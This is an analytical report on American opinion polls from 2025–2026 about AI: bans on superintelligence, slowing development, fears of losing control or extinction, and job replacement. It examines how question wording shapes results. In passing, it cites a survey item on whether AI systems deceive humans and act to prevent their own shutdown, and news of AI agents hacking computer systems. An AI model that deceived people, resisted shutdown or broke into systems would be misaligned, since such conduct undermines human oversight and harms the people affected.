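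The 58% who were opposed is close to the 64% who didn't support building superintelligence a year earlier, and far above the 30% who said it should never be built. This makes sense if most people who want proof of safety answer "oppose" when a poll offers no conditional answer. Some may also have objected to companies building superintelligence but felt differently about a public laboratory. The two surveys aren't fully independent, because Bryson Gillette ran both. It is a public affairs and communications firm, so it has a commercial interest in polls that attract attention, and the later poll was easy to turn into a headline a week before the midterm elections.

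### Safeguards or a ban

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of how much support for a ban depends on the alternative. In June 2026, the think tank asked 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels to choose between pairs of policies for the most advanced AI. Mandatory standards would require companies to build in protections against extreme risks. The ban would prohibit anyone from building systems more powerful than today's until research had proved them safe. With no regulation, users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity.

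| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The results form a consistent ranking, with standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. The think tank could have reported that Americans favor banning more powerful AI by almost four to one if it had published only the bottom row, which compares a ban with no regulation. Support for the ban falls by 42 points when standards are an option, so most of its supporters evidently preferred it to no regulation but not to standards.

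Questions about data centres showed the same pattern. When the alternative was a local data centre with no rules for its AI systems, 57% chose to ban the data centre. When the alternative was a data centre with guardrails, 38% chose the identically worded ban and 47% chose the regulated data centre.

The 21% of voters who backed a ban on AI systems more powerful than those of June 2026 may not include everyone who wants to ban superintelligence. That ban would cover many systems well short of superintelligence, so a person could reject it and still want to stop companies from building AI that surpasses humans. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 8% disagreed. If no company can demonstrate control, this rule amounts to a ban on superintelligence, but it would still allow less powerful systems. The question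 also offered no alternative policy.

The poll also described mandatory standards generously, as rules that would prevent people from using AI to make biological weapons and prevent AI from evading human control. A voter who believes this has little reason to want a ban as well. Supporters of a ban generally doubt that any available standard could prevent these dangers. The poll measures what people would choose if regulation worked as described, but it doesn't settle whether regulation would work that way.

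The AI Policy Institute says that it polls the public to inform policymakers, and its report presents required safeguards as the position of a bipartisan majority. The question design favours that position, because a compromise that promises both safety and continued progress will usually beat options that give up one or the other. But majorities also supported oversight under other wordings. Across eight questions, support ranged from 59% for federal national security tests to 78% for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation.

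### Slowing down or stopping

Other polls in September 2026 asked how AI development as a whole should proceed. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gave adults four options, 30% thought US companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% thought they should slow down. In a separate question, 86% wanted to require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development.

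Earlier in the month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also concluded that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 US adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. The poll did not offer slowing down as an option. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% wanted to pause AI development, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know. A pause was more popular among people who voted for the Democrats in 2024 (58%) than among Trump voters (44%).

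People who wanted to slow down had to choose one of these answers. Suppose that the two polls sampled people with the same views, that everyone in Quinnipiac's "stop" group would have chosen Politico's pause, and that the only others to choose it would have come from the "slow down" group. Then about two in five of the 47% who wanted to slow down would have chosen the pause, accounting for 18 of its 48 points. The rest of that group would have said "continue" or "don't know". These assumptions surely don't hold exactly, but a result of "48% want a pause" can evidently include many people who would prefer something milder.

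The options also included reasons. According to *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian article about the poll, the first was that AI is already advanced enough and further improvement should be paused. The second was that work on more powerful models should continue because they could bring great benefits. Neither quite fits someone who is disappointed with today's AI but still wants a pause for safety reasons, which may partly explain why 22% didn't know.

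Quinnipiac University and the news organisations CBS and Politico have less at stake in the policy than the Future of Life Institute or Data for Progress, but they want newsworthy results. They also polled in a month when AI safety was constantly in the news. Days before the Politico poll, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown. Public support for slowing down may therefore have been unusually high when they polled.

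### What people would give up

*Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (The Daily Beast, 2025) reports that 77% of respondents to a 2025 Axios and Harris poll wanted companies to get AI right even if this means slower progress, rather than move fast even if this means mistakes. It's easy to favour caution when it appears to have no downside, and few people want companies to get things wrong, so it's more surprising that 23% chose speed.

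Opponents of a slowdown most often warn that China would overtake the United States. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters in which eight in ten preferred careful development to manage the risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. But the question doesn't quite force a choice between caution and staying ahead, since a voter could choose careful development in the belief that the United States would stay ahead anyway.

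In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, slightly under half of people thought it was extremely or very important for the government to compete with China on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten thought the same about keeping AI under human control. People could rate both goals highly, but the gap suggests that most would put human control first. Trump voters seem more divided. In the Politico poll, almost half of them thought the United States shouldn't fall behind other countries on AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

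### Whether AI is moving too fast

Questions about the pace of AI development are simpler to compare over time because they don't require an opinion on any policy. In 2023, 49% of the AIMS respondents said AI development was too fast, 30% said its pace was fine and 2.5% said it was too slow. In the Associated Press poll of October 2026, 64% said it was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow.

The 15-point rise shrinks to five points when people without an opinion are excluded. AIMS offered "not sure" as an answer, and 19% chose it, whereas nearly everyone in the newer poll gave an opinion. Among those with an opinion, the share who said "too fast" was 60% in AIMS (48.9 / (48.9 + 30.0 + 2.5)) and 65% in 2026. Because the polls used different samples and slightly different wording, a five-point gap could easily mean that nothing has changed. Both polls' figures are lower than the 71% who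 said AI was moving too quickly in a 2026 survey by the Economist and YouGov, according to TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is*.

In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, as reported in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The models available then were far weaker than those of 2026.

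## How many people fear losing control of AI or being wiped out by it?

Between a third and two fifths of Americans think AI poses a serious risk to human survival. About a quarter see little or no risk, and the rest are in between or unsure. These estimates come from three national polls in September and October 2026, whose headline figures differ widely. In one, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In another, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In the third, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

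### Three polls in five weeks

In Politico's mid-September poll, Public First also asked how great the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain", 20% significant and 26% moderate. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

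The Quinnipiac University Poll asked people how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with four possible answers from "very concerned" to "not concerned at all". It published the results on 30 September.

The third poll, for ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, asked about extinction alongside other risks from the growth of AI, such as hacking and job losses. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) gives the share who saw a high risk of each. Ipsos interviewed 2,545 adults from its probability-based panel between 9 and 13 October, according to a note in The Pulse of NH's reprint of the article.

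| | Quinnipiac | Politico and Public First | ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people rated | Their concern that AI could threaten human survival | The risk that AI destroys humanity | The risk of human extinction due to AI |
| Strongest answers | Very concerned: 38% | Almost certain: 17%; significant risk: 20% | High risk: 33% |
| Middle answers | Somewhat concerned: 35% | Moderate risk: 26% | All other answers, or none: 67% |
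| Weakest answers | Not so concerned: 14%; not concerned at all: 11% | Very small risk or none: 22% | |
| No opinion | 2% | 15% | |
| Headline figure | 73% | 63% | 33% |

The "no opinion" figures are 100% minus the other answers, so they could include people who skipped the question. The 33% probably combines two answers, because 聯合新聞網's *美67％民眾不認同川普放任AI發展*, a Taiwanese report on the Washington Post's findings, says that about a third considered the extinction risk "high or very high". iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech report, describes the answers about job losses in the same way.

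The shares of people giving the strongest answer are close, at 38%, 37% and 33%. Most of the difference between the headline figures comes from whether they count the middle answers. Quinnipiac's 73% includes people who were somewhat concerned, and Politico's 63% includes people who saw a moderate risk, but the ABC figure leaves out everyone who answered below "high".

Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone might well tell Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned and tell Public First that the risk is moderate, but she probably wouldn't tell Ipsos that it is high. The same belief would then count towards two of the headline figures but not the third.

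The ten-point gap between the other two headline figures comes from people without an opinion. Among those who gave one, 74% were at least somewhat concerned in the Quinnipiac poll (73 / 98), and 74% saw at least a moderate risk in the Politico poll (63 / 85).

The strongest answers match less well by this method, at 39% for Quinnipiac and 44% for Politico, so the close match between 38% and 37% is partly luck. The four-point gap between Politico's 37% and ABC's 33% is slightly larger than sampling error would explain. The stated margins are 2.2 and 2 points, so the margin for the difference is √(2.2² + 2²), or about 3.0 points. It could be nearer 3.6, because Ipsos put some questions to only half its sample. The gap is still small compared with the 40 points between the highest and lowest headline figures.

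The partisan gap also depends on what level of perceived risk counts as fear. In the Politico poll, as reported by The Blaze, 17% of both Trump and Harris voters from 2024 chose "almost certain". Adding those who saw a significant risk brings the figures to 34% of Trump voters and 43% of Harris voters. In the ABC poll, 24% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats saw a high risk.

### What counts as a high risk

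The three polls measured different things, so their similar results (38%, 37% and 33%) don't show that these shares of Americans hold the same belief. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were, and people can be very concerned about something they think is unlikely. The other two polls asked people to judge a risk but didn't define "significant" or "high". Most people would call a one in ten chance of rain low but a one in ten chance of human extinction very high, so someone who saw a high risk may still have expected humanity to survive.

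The outcomes also differ, because people could overcome a threat to their survival but not extinction. None of the published results gives a time frame, so respondents could have been thinking of the next five years or the next five hundred.

Jain's poll for the magazine The Argument comes closer to measuring whether people expect extinction. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. This is less than the 33% who saw a high risk in the ABC poll and more than the 17% who chose "almost certain" in the Politico poll, which is the order one would expect if people took the words literally. But Jain polled voters in late May and early June, before AI safety came to dominate the news in September, so the difference from the later polls might also reflect a change in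 opinion.

Surveys that ask whether extinction is "likely" still get different results. In the 2023 survey by Anthis and colleagues, about 48% agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, 21 points more than in the survey three years later. The tendency to agree with survey statements, which would have raised the 2023 figure, is a likelier explanation than a real drop in fear, since AI became much more capable over those three years. The samples also differed, as one covered adults and the other registered voters.

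The 17% who chose "almost certain" are harder to interpret. If 17% of adults thought AI would almost certainly kill them and their children, it would surely show in how they live and vote. Some probably do believe it. Others may have meant that AI is almost certainly *able* to destroy humanity. Landymore paraphrases the answer that way, while The Blaze takes it to mean that AI will destroy humanity. Some may have chosen the most dramatic answer to express how much they dislike AI.

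News reports tend to drop these distinctions. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that 63% say "AI could destroy humanity one day". Taken literally, that figure is too low, because anyone who sees even a very small risk also thinks AI could destroy humanity. The wording also sounds more alarming than the answers were, since more than two fifths of the 63% chose "moderate". Landymore's headline goes further and calls the majority "terrified", although the question he reports was about risk, not fear.

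### Losing control without dying out

Loss of control means people can no longer direct, correct or switch off AI systems. This could lead to extinction, but people might also survive under AI systems that run the economy badly, or that run it well and leave people with no say. Extinction could also happen without loss of control, for example if a group used an AI system it controlled to design a pathogen that caused a pandemic.

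Many respondents probably don't separate losing control of AI from being wiped out by it. In the 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, equal shares of people accepted loss of control and extinction as good reasons not to build superhuman AI. But when pollsters ask about control alone, more people worry about it than about extinction.

Mousicos reports that 61% of the registered voters in Bryson Gillette's September 2026 poll believed humans would keep little or no control over superintelligent AI if it were built.

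If the ABC poll's respondents held the same views as Bryson Gillette's, at least 28% of Americans (61 − 33) expect people to have little or no control over superintelligent AI but don't see a high risk of extinction. Some of them may expect people to survive with machines in charge. Others may think that nobody will build superintelligence. Bryson Gillette asked what would happen if someone did, while the ABC poll asked about the growth of AI in general, so a person who considers superintelligence impossible could say it would be uncontrollable without fearing it.

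"Little or no control" also covers two very different situations. Governments have little control over financial markets, but they can close a stock exchange. Someone who expects people to have that kind of limited control over superintelligence is less pessimistic than someone who expects them to have none.

The largest figure about control comes from the October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, in which about eight in ten adults rated human control of AI as extremely or very important. People can consider control very important without expecting to lose it, and hardly anyone would say it is unimportant.

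Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that only about half of the people in the same poll thought promoting innovation was highly important, so they didn't simply call everything important. But they were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to keep AI under control, so the poll can't show that people worry more about control than about jobs.

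"Control" can also mean having a say in everyday uses of AI. Pew Research Center (2025) found that a majority of Americans want more control over how AI is used in their own lives, which could mean turning off AI summaries in a search engine or refusing to let an algorithm assess a job application. The same person may also want human control over superintelligence, but a company could let everyone turn off its chatbot and still lose control of the model behind it. Some people who told the Associated Press that human control was important may have been thinking of everyday uses, such as AI on their phones.

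### The machine or the people using it

When Quinnipiac also asked people to choose between two dangers, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% had no opinion. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others.

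His conclusion fits the answers, but the 33% includes only people who fear autonomous AI more than human misuse. It leaves out those who fear both but fear misuse slightly more, so it is not the total share of Americans who fear autonomous AI. In a September 2026 CBS News poll that didn't make people choose between the dangers, most Americans were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

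The phrase "autonomous AI agents" may also have put some people off choosing that answer. Many people wouldn't know that an agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as writing and running programs. One person harming another is easier to understand. If people tend to choose the answer they understand, the question overstates how much more they fear misuse.

Even people who understood both options may have found it hard to choose. If a company rushes out a system it can't control, the damage done by the machine also results from a human decision, so someone who blames the company could reasonably choose either answer.

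An older question mixes the two dangers. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a poll for an advocacy group, asked whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, "for instance" to develop weapons of mass destruction or to blackmail users. 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. It's perhaps surprising that over a third didn't say yes, given such alarming examples. Developing a weapon suggests a human culprit, but blackmailing users sounds like something the AI system itself would do, so we can't tell which danger the 63% had in mind.

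### Suspicion of AI companies

Many people are suspicious of the companies that build AI as well as criminals who might misuse it. In May 2026, CBS News asked respondents, yes or no, whether AI companies and developers were encouraging the use of AI for each of four purposes.

| Purpose | Yes |
|---|---|
| Give themselves more power | 78% |
| Replace human workers with AI | 78% |
| Make scientific and medical advancements | 71% |
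| Make tasks easier for people | 68% |

At least 49% of respondents must have said yes to both power and science (78 + 71 − 100), meaning they think the companies want to gain power and also to cure diseases. Most people evidently don't see the companies as simply good or bad.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none, while 24% had some or a lot. Yet The Express Tribune reports that about half of respondents in the Politico poll thought those leaders sincerely believed their own warnings that AI could kill humanity. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make the products look more powerful. Many people therefore seem to think the leaders mean their warnings, even though they don't trust them. People who distrust a manufacturer's advertising may still believe him when he says his product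 is dangerous, because saying so could hurt his business.

Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, which covers many subjects besides AI, also points to worry about people and institutions. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI harming the political process was the third most common fear in spring 2026, and AI hurting the economy was the seventh. Corrupt government officials came first, as they do every year, and another world war came second. People who distrust politicians can fear what AI will do to elections without expecting it to escape human control.

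### Whether the fear comes from films

People who dismiss fear of AI as science fiction may mean that the danger isn't real or that the fear comes from films. No poll can settle whether the danger is real. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* makes this point about the Politico results, warning against treating majority opinion as a guide to reality. Poll answers do offer some evidence about whether the fear comes from films.

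In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% of respondents were concerned about human survival, but only 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents than about human misuse. At least 40% of the sample were therefore worried about survival without considering autonomous machines the greater danger. Most of them were presumably more worried about people using AI to do terrible things. If people had taken their fears mainly from films like *The Terminator*, more of them would presumably picture machines turning on humanity by themselves.

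Respondents to the ABC poll rated all the reported risks on the same scale, and extinction came last. One might expect people who had confused films with reality to rate it highly, because it is the most cinematic risk.

| Risk from the growth of AI | "High risk" |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| The loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
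| Growing economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

The ranking seems to reflect the news more than films. Hacking came first, and by October 2026 newspapers had been reporting for months on AI agents that broke into computer systems. This suggests that most people can tell a familiar danger from a remote one, though 33% is still a large share for the most extreme outcome on the list.

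In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, respondents who scored high on knowledge of what current AI systems can do were even more likely than others to accept the risks as good reasons not to build advanced AI. This is limited evidence against the idea that the fear comes from confusing films with real technology. If it did, people who knew more about AI should be less worried.

But the score depended partly on whether people knew that AI systems can deceive humans and can act to prevent their own shutdown. Just under half got the deception question right, and fewer got the shutdown question right. Anyone who believes AI can do these things has reason to worry about control, whether the belief comes from a research paper or a film. A person who assumed the worst about AI could have got both questions right without knowing anything about it. The result would be more convincing if the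 institute had tested knowledge unrelated to danger.

The same survey found that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Respondents could believe this and still think that good rules would prevent the harm. The statement is also easy to accept because "proper" safeguards are by definition the ones that work.

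People still use films to talk about the danger. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator* himself when the Associated Press interviewed him for its October 2026 report. "People relate to that," he said, adding that he had no way to control where AI was going. But his biggest concern was the loss of jobs, including his own, and he could already picture self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night.

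## How much do people fear being replaced at work?

About seven in ten Americans expect AI to leave fewer jobs for people, but only three or four in ten American workers worry that it will replace them.

### How many expect fewer jobs

In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults how AI would affect the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. Of these, 71% expected fewer jobs (up from 64% in August 2024), 5% expected more, 10% expected little difference and 14% weren't sure. The increase since 2024 seems to have come mostly from people who had expected little difference, whose share fell from 14% to 10%, while the share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%.

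Quinnipiac University polls found a faster change. In March 2026, 70% of adults thought AI was likely to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% eleven months earlier, while the share expecting an increase fell from 13% to 7%. Quinnipiac's 56% in 2025 was lower than Pew's figure from the year before, so some of the difference between the two trends must come from how the polls were conducted rather than from changes in public opinion. Quinnipiac interviews people by phone and didn't specify a time frame, whereas Pew surveys mostly online and asked about the next 20 years.

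In the October 2026 poll for ABC, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 65% saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs. That question is slightly different from Pew's. Someone who expects AI to eliminate millions of jobs and create just as many could call the risk high and still tell Pew that AI won't make much difference.

In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults, 71% feared a harsher outcome, that AI could put people out of work permanently (Ticong, 2025, *71% of Americans Say AI Could 'Put People Out of Work Permanently'*). "Permanently" seems to rule out finding other work after retraining, but people may fear this outcome without expecting it.

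The lowest recent figure comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which found in June and July 2026 that 58% expected AI to have a negative impact on jobs over the next ten years. Only 12% expected a positive impact, and 23% expected equal good and bad effects. Pew and Quinnipiac didn't offer that last answer, and some who chose it would probably have predicted fewer jobs if asked only about the number of jobs. Of the six areas the centre covered that summer, the balance of opinion was worse than for jobs only on privacy and children's safety online.

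### Society and self

Far fewer people worry about their own jobs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that early that year, 41% of employed Americans were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI. The centre's full results put the figure at 29% because they include the 30% of adults who weren't working.

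In the March Quinnipiac poll, 30% of workers were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier, and 48% weren't concerned at all. Losing a few hours is less serious than becoming obsolete, which may explain why the Annenberg figure is higher. Some people may also be reluctant to tell a phone interviewer that a machine could do their job.

In the Quinnipiac poll, about 72% of workers expected AI to reduce job opportunities, and 69% had little or no concern about their own job, so at least 41% (72 + 69 − 100) held both views.

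The same pattern appears when people rate the risks of AI in general. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey that asked 2,519 American adults how risky AI would be for society, for the average American and for themselves. For society, 48.6% gave one of the two highest ratings, compared with 34.7% for the average American and 24.1% for themselves. The summary describes these ratings as "very or extremely" risky, but the table labels them "mostly" and "very" risky, so the summary may overstate how alarmed respondents were.

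| Survey | About society or the country | About oneself | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Fewer job opportunities: 70% | Concerned that own job may become obsolete: 30% of workers | 40 |
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | AI is risky for society: 48.6% | AI is risky for me: 24.1% | 24.5 |
| Annenberg, 2026 | Negative impact on jobs: 58% | Worried about own job or hours: 41% of workers | 17 |
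| ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos, October 2026 | AI is bad for society: 57% | AI is bad for me: 49% | 8 |

The gap between people's answers about society and about themselves is smallest in the ABC poll, which offered the same answer choices for both and made people choose between good and bad. The gap in the Quinnipiac poll is five times as large, but it comes from comparing people's predictions about society with their worries about themselves. Someone can be certain that AI will reduce the number of jobs and still have no reason to worry about their own.

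Workers can expect AI to reduce the number of jobs without expecting to lose their own. If AI eliminates one job in ten, nine workers in ten will keep theirs. A worker who plans to retire in five years also need not feel threatened by Pew's 20-year forecast. The job market can even shrink without dismissals if employers stop replacing people who leave. In an October 2025 CBS News poll, most workers felt at least somewhat secure in their current job, but most Americans thought it would be hard to find the kind of job they wanted.

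The gap between two percentages therefore can't show that people are fooling themselves. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, said people seem more willing to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves losing out in it. Her description fits the answers well, but people could have several reasons for giving them.

### Optimism, knowledge or the news

People may be more hopeful about themselves than about others. Eom and colleagues provide the best evidence for this, because they asked people to rate the risk both to themselves and to the average American. If everyone judged the risks accurately, the two ratings should have roughly the same mean. With the five answers scored from 1 to 5, the mean was 3.2 for the average American and 2.8 for oneself. Some of this difference could be accurate, since people who join an online survey panel may cope with new technology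 better than most.

Optimism doesn't explain the survey's answers about benefits as well. Optimists should expect AI to bring them more benefit, as well as less harm, than it brings other people. But 25.3% of respondents expected AI to be highly beneficial to them personally, close to the 22.7% who expected this for the average American, and the mean ratings were almost identical. Respondents also didn't rate both risks and benefits lower for themselves, as they should have if they thought AI would barely affect them.

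Another possibility is that workers know their own jobs better than other people's. A roofer can see that a chatbot doesn't lay tiles, but he knows about programmers' work only secondhand. The Quinnipiac results offer some support for this. Blue-collar and white-collar workers were about equally likely to expect fewer job opportunities (73% and 71%), but 22% of blue-collar workers were concerned about their own job, compared with 32% of white-collar workers. White-collar workers, the more concerned group, were also much more likely to use AI at work (49% against 18%). The poll included only 800 workers. If the two groups were about the same size, the margin of error for the difference in concern is nearly 8 points, so the 10-point gap is only just large enough to be convincing.

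Knowing a job well can make someone more afraid of being replaced. Fortune reports that Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, imagined how driverless trucks would load and unload along the I-35 motorway. "I can just see that happening," he said. He is a blue-collar worker, but he drives long stretches of motorway, which is the work that makers of self-driving trucks hope to automate.

The CBS poll of October 2025 is harder to explain by workers' knowledge of what AI can't do in their line of work. Most felt secure at the time, but workers expected AI, on balance, to reduce the number of jobs in their own field over the next ten years. If that knowledge made them feel safe, they should have expected their field to be safe too. But the two questions covered different periods, and someone could reasonably feel safe this year and not in 2035.

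News coverage may also widen the gap, because people learn about the national job market mostly from the news but see their own workplace every day. In *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*, Birnbaum (2026) points out that public fears mirror warnings from prominent people in the AI industry, such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had predicted an "unusually painful" disruption of the job market.

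In the Quinnipiac polls, personal concern rose by 9 points in a year, while the share of people expecting fewer jobs rose by 14. The increasing warnings in the news wouldn't explain the rise in personal concern if they affected only what people think about the country. People may have begun to apply the warnings to themselves, or AI may have become more visible at work. The polls can't separate these explanations, because the share of adults who had used AI to analyse data also rose over the same period, from 17% to 27%.

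A better survey could help separate these three explanations. Researchers could ask a nurse how likely AI is to replace her, another nurse on her ward, and an accountant. If she is just optimistic, she should rate herself as safer than her colleague. If she is judging from what she knows about nursing, she should rate both nurses alike, and perhaps the accountant as less safe. To test the effect of news, researchers could give a random half of the sample an article about AI and redundancies and see whether it changed only their forecast for the country or also their worry about their own jobs. Finding out whether people are right to feel safe would take longer, because researchers would have to follow the same workers for years and record who lost their jobs. The polls described here did none of this, and all three explanations could be partly true.

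### Replaced by a person or by a robot

Pollsters who ask about job loss rarely ask who or what takes over the job. In *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019) found that people react differently to replacement by a robot than by another person, and that this difference depends on whether the job is their own or someone else's. They ran 11 scenario studies and surveys with about 2,000 people in Europe and North America.

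Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot over being replaced by a human?* (2019) describes the basic design, in which participants read about a firm that needed to cut costs and could replace its employees with either new employees or robots. The researchers randomly assigned some people to judge this as observers and others to imagine being one of the employees about to lose their jobs.

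Reynolds (2019) reports in *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* that 67% of observers preferred the firm to hire humans. Only 40% of those who imagined losing their own job did, so most of them preferred a robot to take over. Because participants were randomly assigned a perspective, the 27-point difference is good evidence that perspective changed their preferences.

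In a later study, the researchers measured how sad, angry or frustrated people felt and found the same reversal. Participants were more upset when robots rather than humans took other people's jobs, but when the job was their own, they were more upset at losing it to a human.

Granulo and colleagues explain this by the threat to people's self-worth. When a firm replaces an employee with another person, the employee naturally compares herself with the newcomer and may conclude that she wasn't good enough. People compare themselves with machines less, so being replaced by one makes them doubt their ability less. An observer's self-worth isn't at stake, so other considerations can influence their view. One may be that someone still has a job if the firm hires a human, while using a robot leaves one job fewer.

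Another result supports this explanation. *Study assesses psychological impact of job losses through technology*, from the Technical University of Munich, where Granulo and Fuchs worked, reports that the threat to self-worth was also smaller when participants imagined losing their job to people who relied on technology such as AI. This makes more sense if participants were comparing abilities, since a rival who depends on a machine hasn't shown that he is more talented. If they had merely disliked being replaced by another human, the rival's use of technology shouldn't have mattered.

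The same participants who preferred to be replaced by a robot saw robots as a greater threat to their economic future than human replacements. According to a summary by the Rotterdam School of Management, at Puntoni's university, this is because people realise that a robot's advantage over them may be permanent. An accountant who loses her job to a better accountant can look for work at another firm, but if software does the accounts better than any human, her skills may be worth little anywhere. Most people in these studies still chose the robot because they felt the threat to their self-worth from a human replacement more strongly than the economic threat.

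These situations were mostly imagined, so participants didn't face a real loss of income, and the economic threat might count for more in real life. However, the researchers found similar effects among people who had recently become unemployed. They also surveyed 296 manufacturing workers, about a third of whom expected technology to replace them soon, and Big Think reports that these workers still preferred robots to humans as replacements.

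The experiments don't show that people mind automation less than the polls suggest, because every participant had to accept that the job would go and chose only who would get it. Choosing a robot as a successor also doesn't mean wanting to work under one. In the March Quinnipiac poll, 80% of Americans said they would refuse a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor. The results may also be out of date. In 2019 few people had talked to a machine that could write a report or argue a point, and people compare themselves with AI systems more naturally as those systems become more like colleagues. If Granulo and colleagues are right about self-worth, losing a job to such a system should hurt more than losing it to a factory robot.

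Fuchs suggested that retraining would help people who lose their jobs to robots more than rebuilding their self-esteem would. He also thought that employee representatives might resist automation less than outsourcing. Both are reasonable guesses from the theory, but the studies tested neither.

### Health workers

Medicine is a useful case because AI already reads scans and suggests diagnoses, while much of nursing is physical work with patients. *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals* (2026) combines five studies in which a total of 926 doctors and nurses in Türkiye completed versions of the AI Anxiety Scale. The average score was 59.26, which the researchers call moderate.

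This average means very little. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 40.54 to 77.97, and 99.1% of the variation between the studies reflects real differences rather than chance. Much of that variation comes from combining two lengths of questionnaire. The two studies that used all 21 statements averaged 73 and 76, while the three that used a 16-statement version averaged 43, 46 and 58. Dividing each total by the number of statements brings the averages much closer together, between 2.7 and 3.6 points per statement. If every study offered the original seven answers, all five groups averaged below the middle answer, which is worth 4 points.

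The largest study, of 402 family doctors, shows what they were anxious about because it reports a separate score for each of the four parts of the scale. These scores again need to be divided by the number of statements in each part.

| Part of the scale | Statements | Average score | Per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use AI | 8 | 24.83 | 3.1 |
| Job replacement | 6 | 21.51 | 3.6 |
| Sociotechnical blindness (what AI might do to people collectively) | 4 | 18.95 | 4.7 |
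| Human-like machines | 3 | 10.99 | 3.7 |

The doctors were more anxious about AI's effects on people in general than about its effects on jobs. American polls show a similar gap, but the comparison is inexact because the scale's job statements aren't only about the respondent's own job.

The review also includes mixed evidence on whether learning about AI reassures people. In several studies, health workers who knew less about AI were more anxious. But when 47 operating-room nurses took a course on AI and robotic nursing, their anxiety rose. The study had no control group, so something other than the course may have caused the increase. Still, a nurse with only a vague idea of what a nursing robot can do might well feel less secure after learning about one in detail.

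### Job fears and wider pessimism

People who expect AI to take jobs also tend to be more pessimistic about its other effects, according to a September 2026 CBS News poll. In March of that year, people who expected fewer jobs were more likely than others to want the government to restrict AI (CBS News, 2026). In May, two thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI, and these people were especially likely to expect job losses (CBS News, 2026).

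One explanation is that fear for jobs turns people against AI in general. Another is that people who distrust companies and governments expect them to handle everything about AI badly, including jobs. Some respondents may just have been gloomy about the economy, which most Americans already rated poorly in the October 2025 CBS poll. None of these polls shows which attitude came first.

Expecting job losses doesn't make people pessimistic about everything AI does. In the spring Annenberg survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research and 16% a negative one. Americans in the September CBS poll were also optimistic about scientific advances, and workers expected AI to make their jobs easier while reducing the number of jobs.

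## Do people fear coming to depend on machines?

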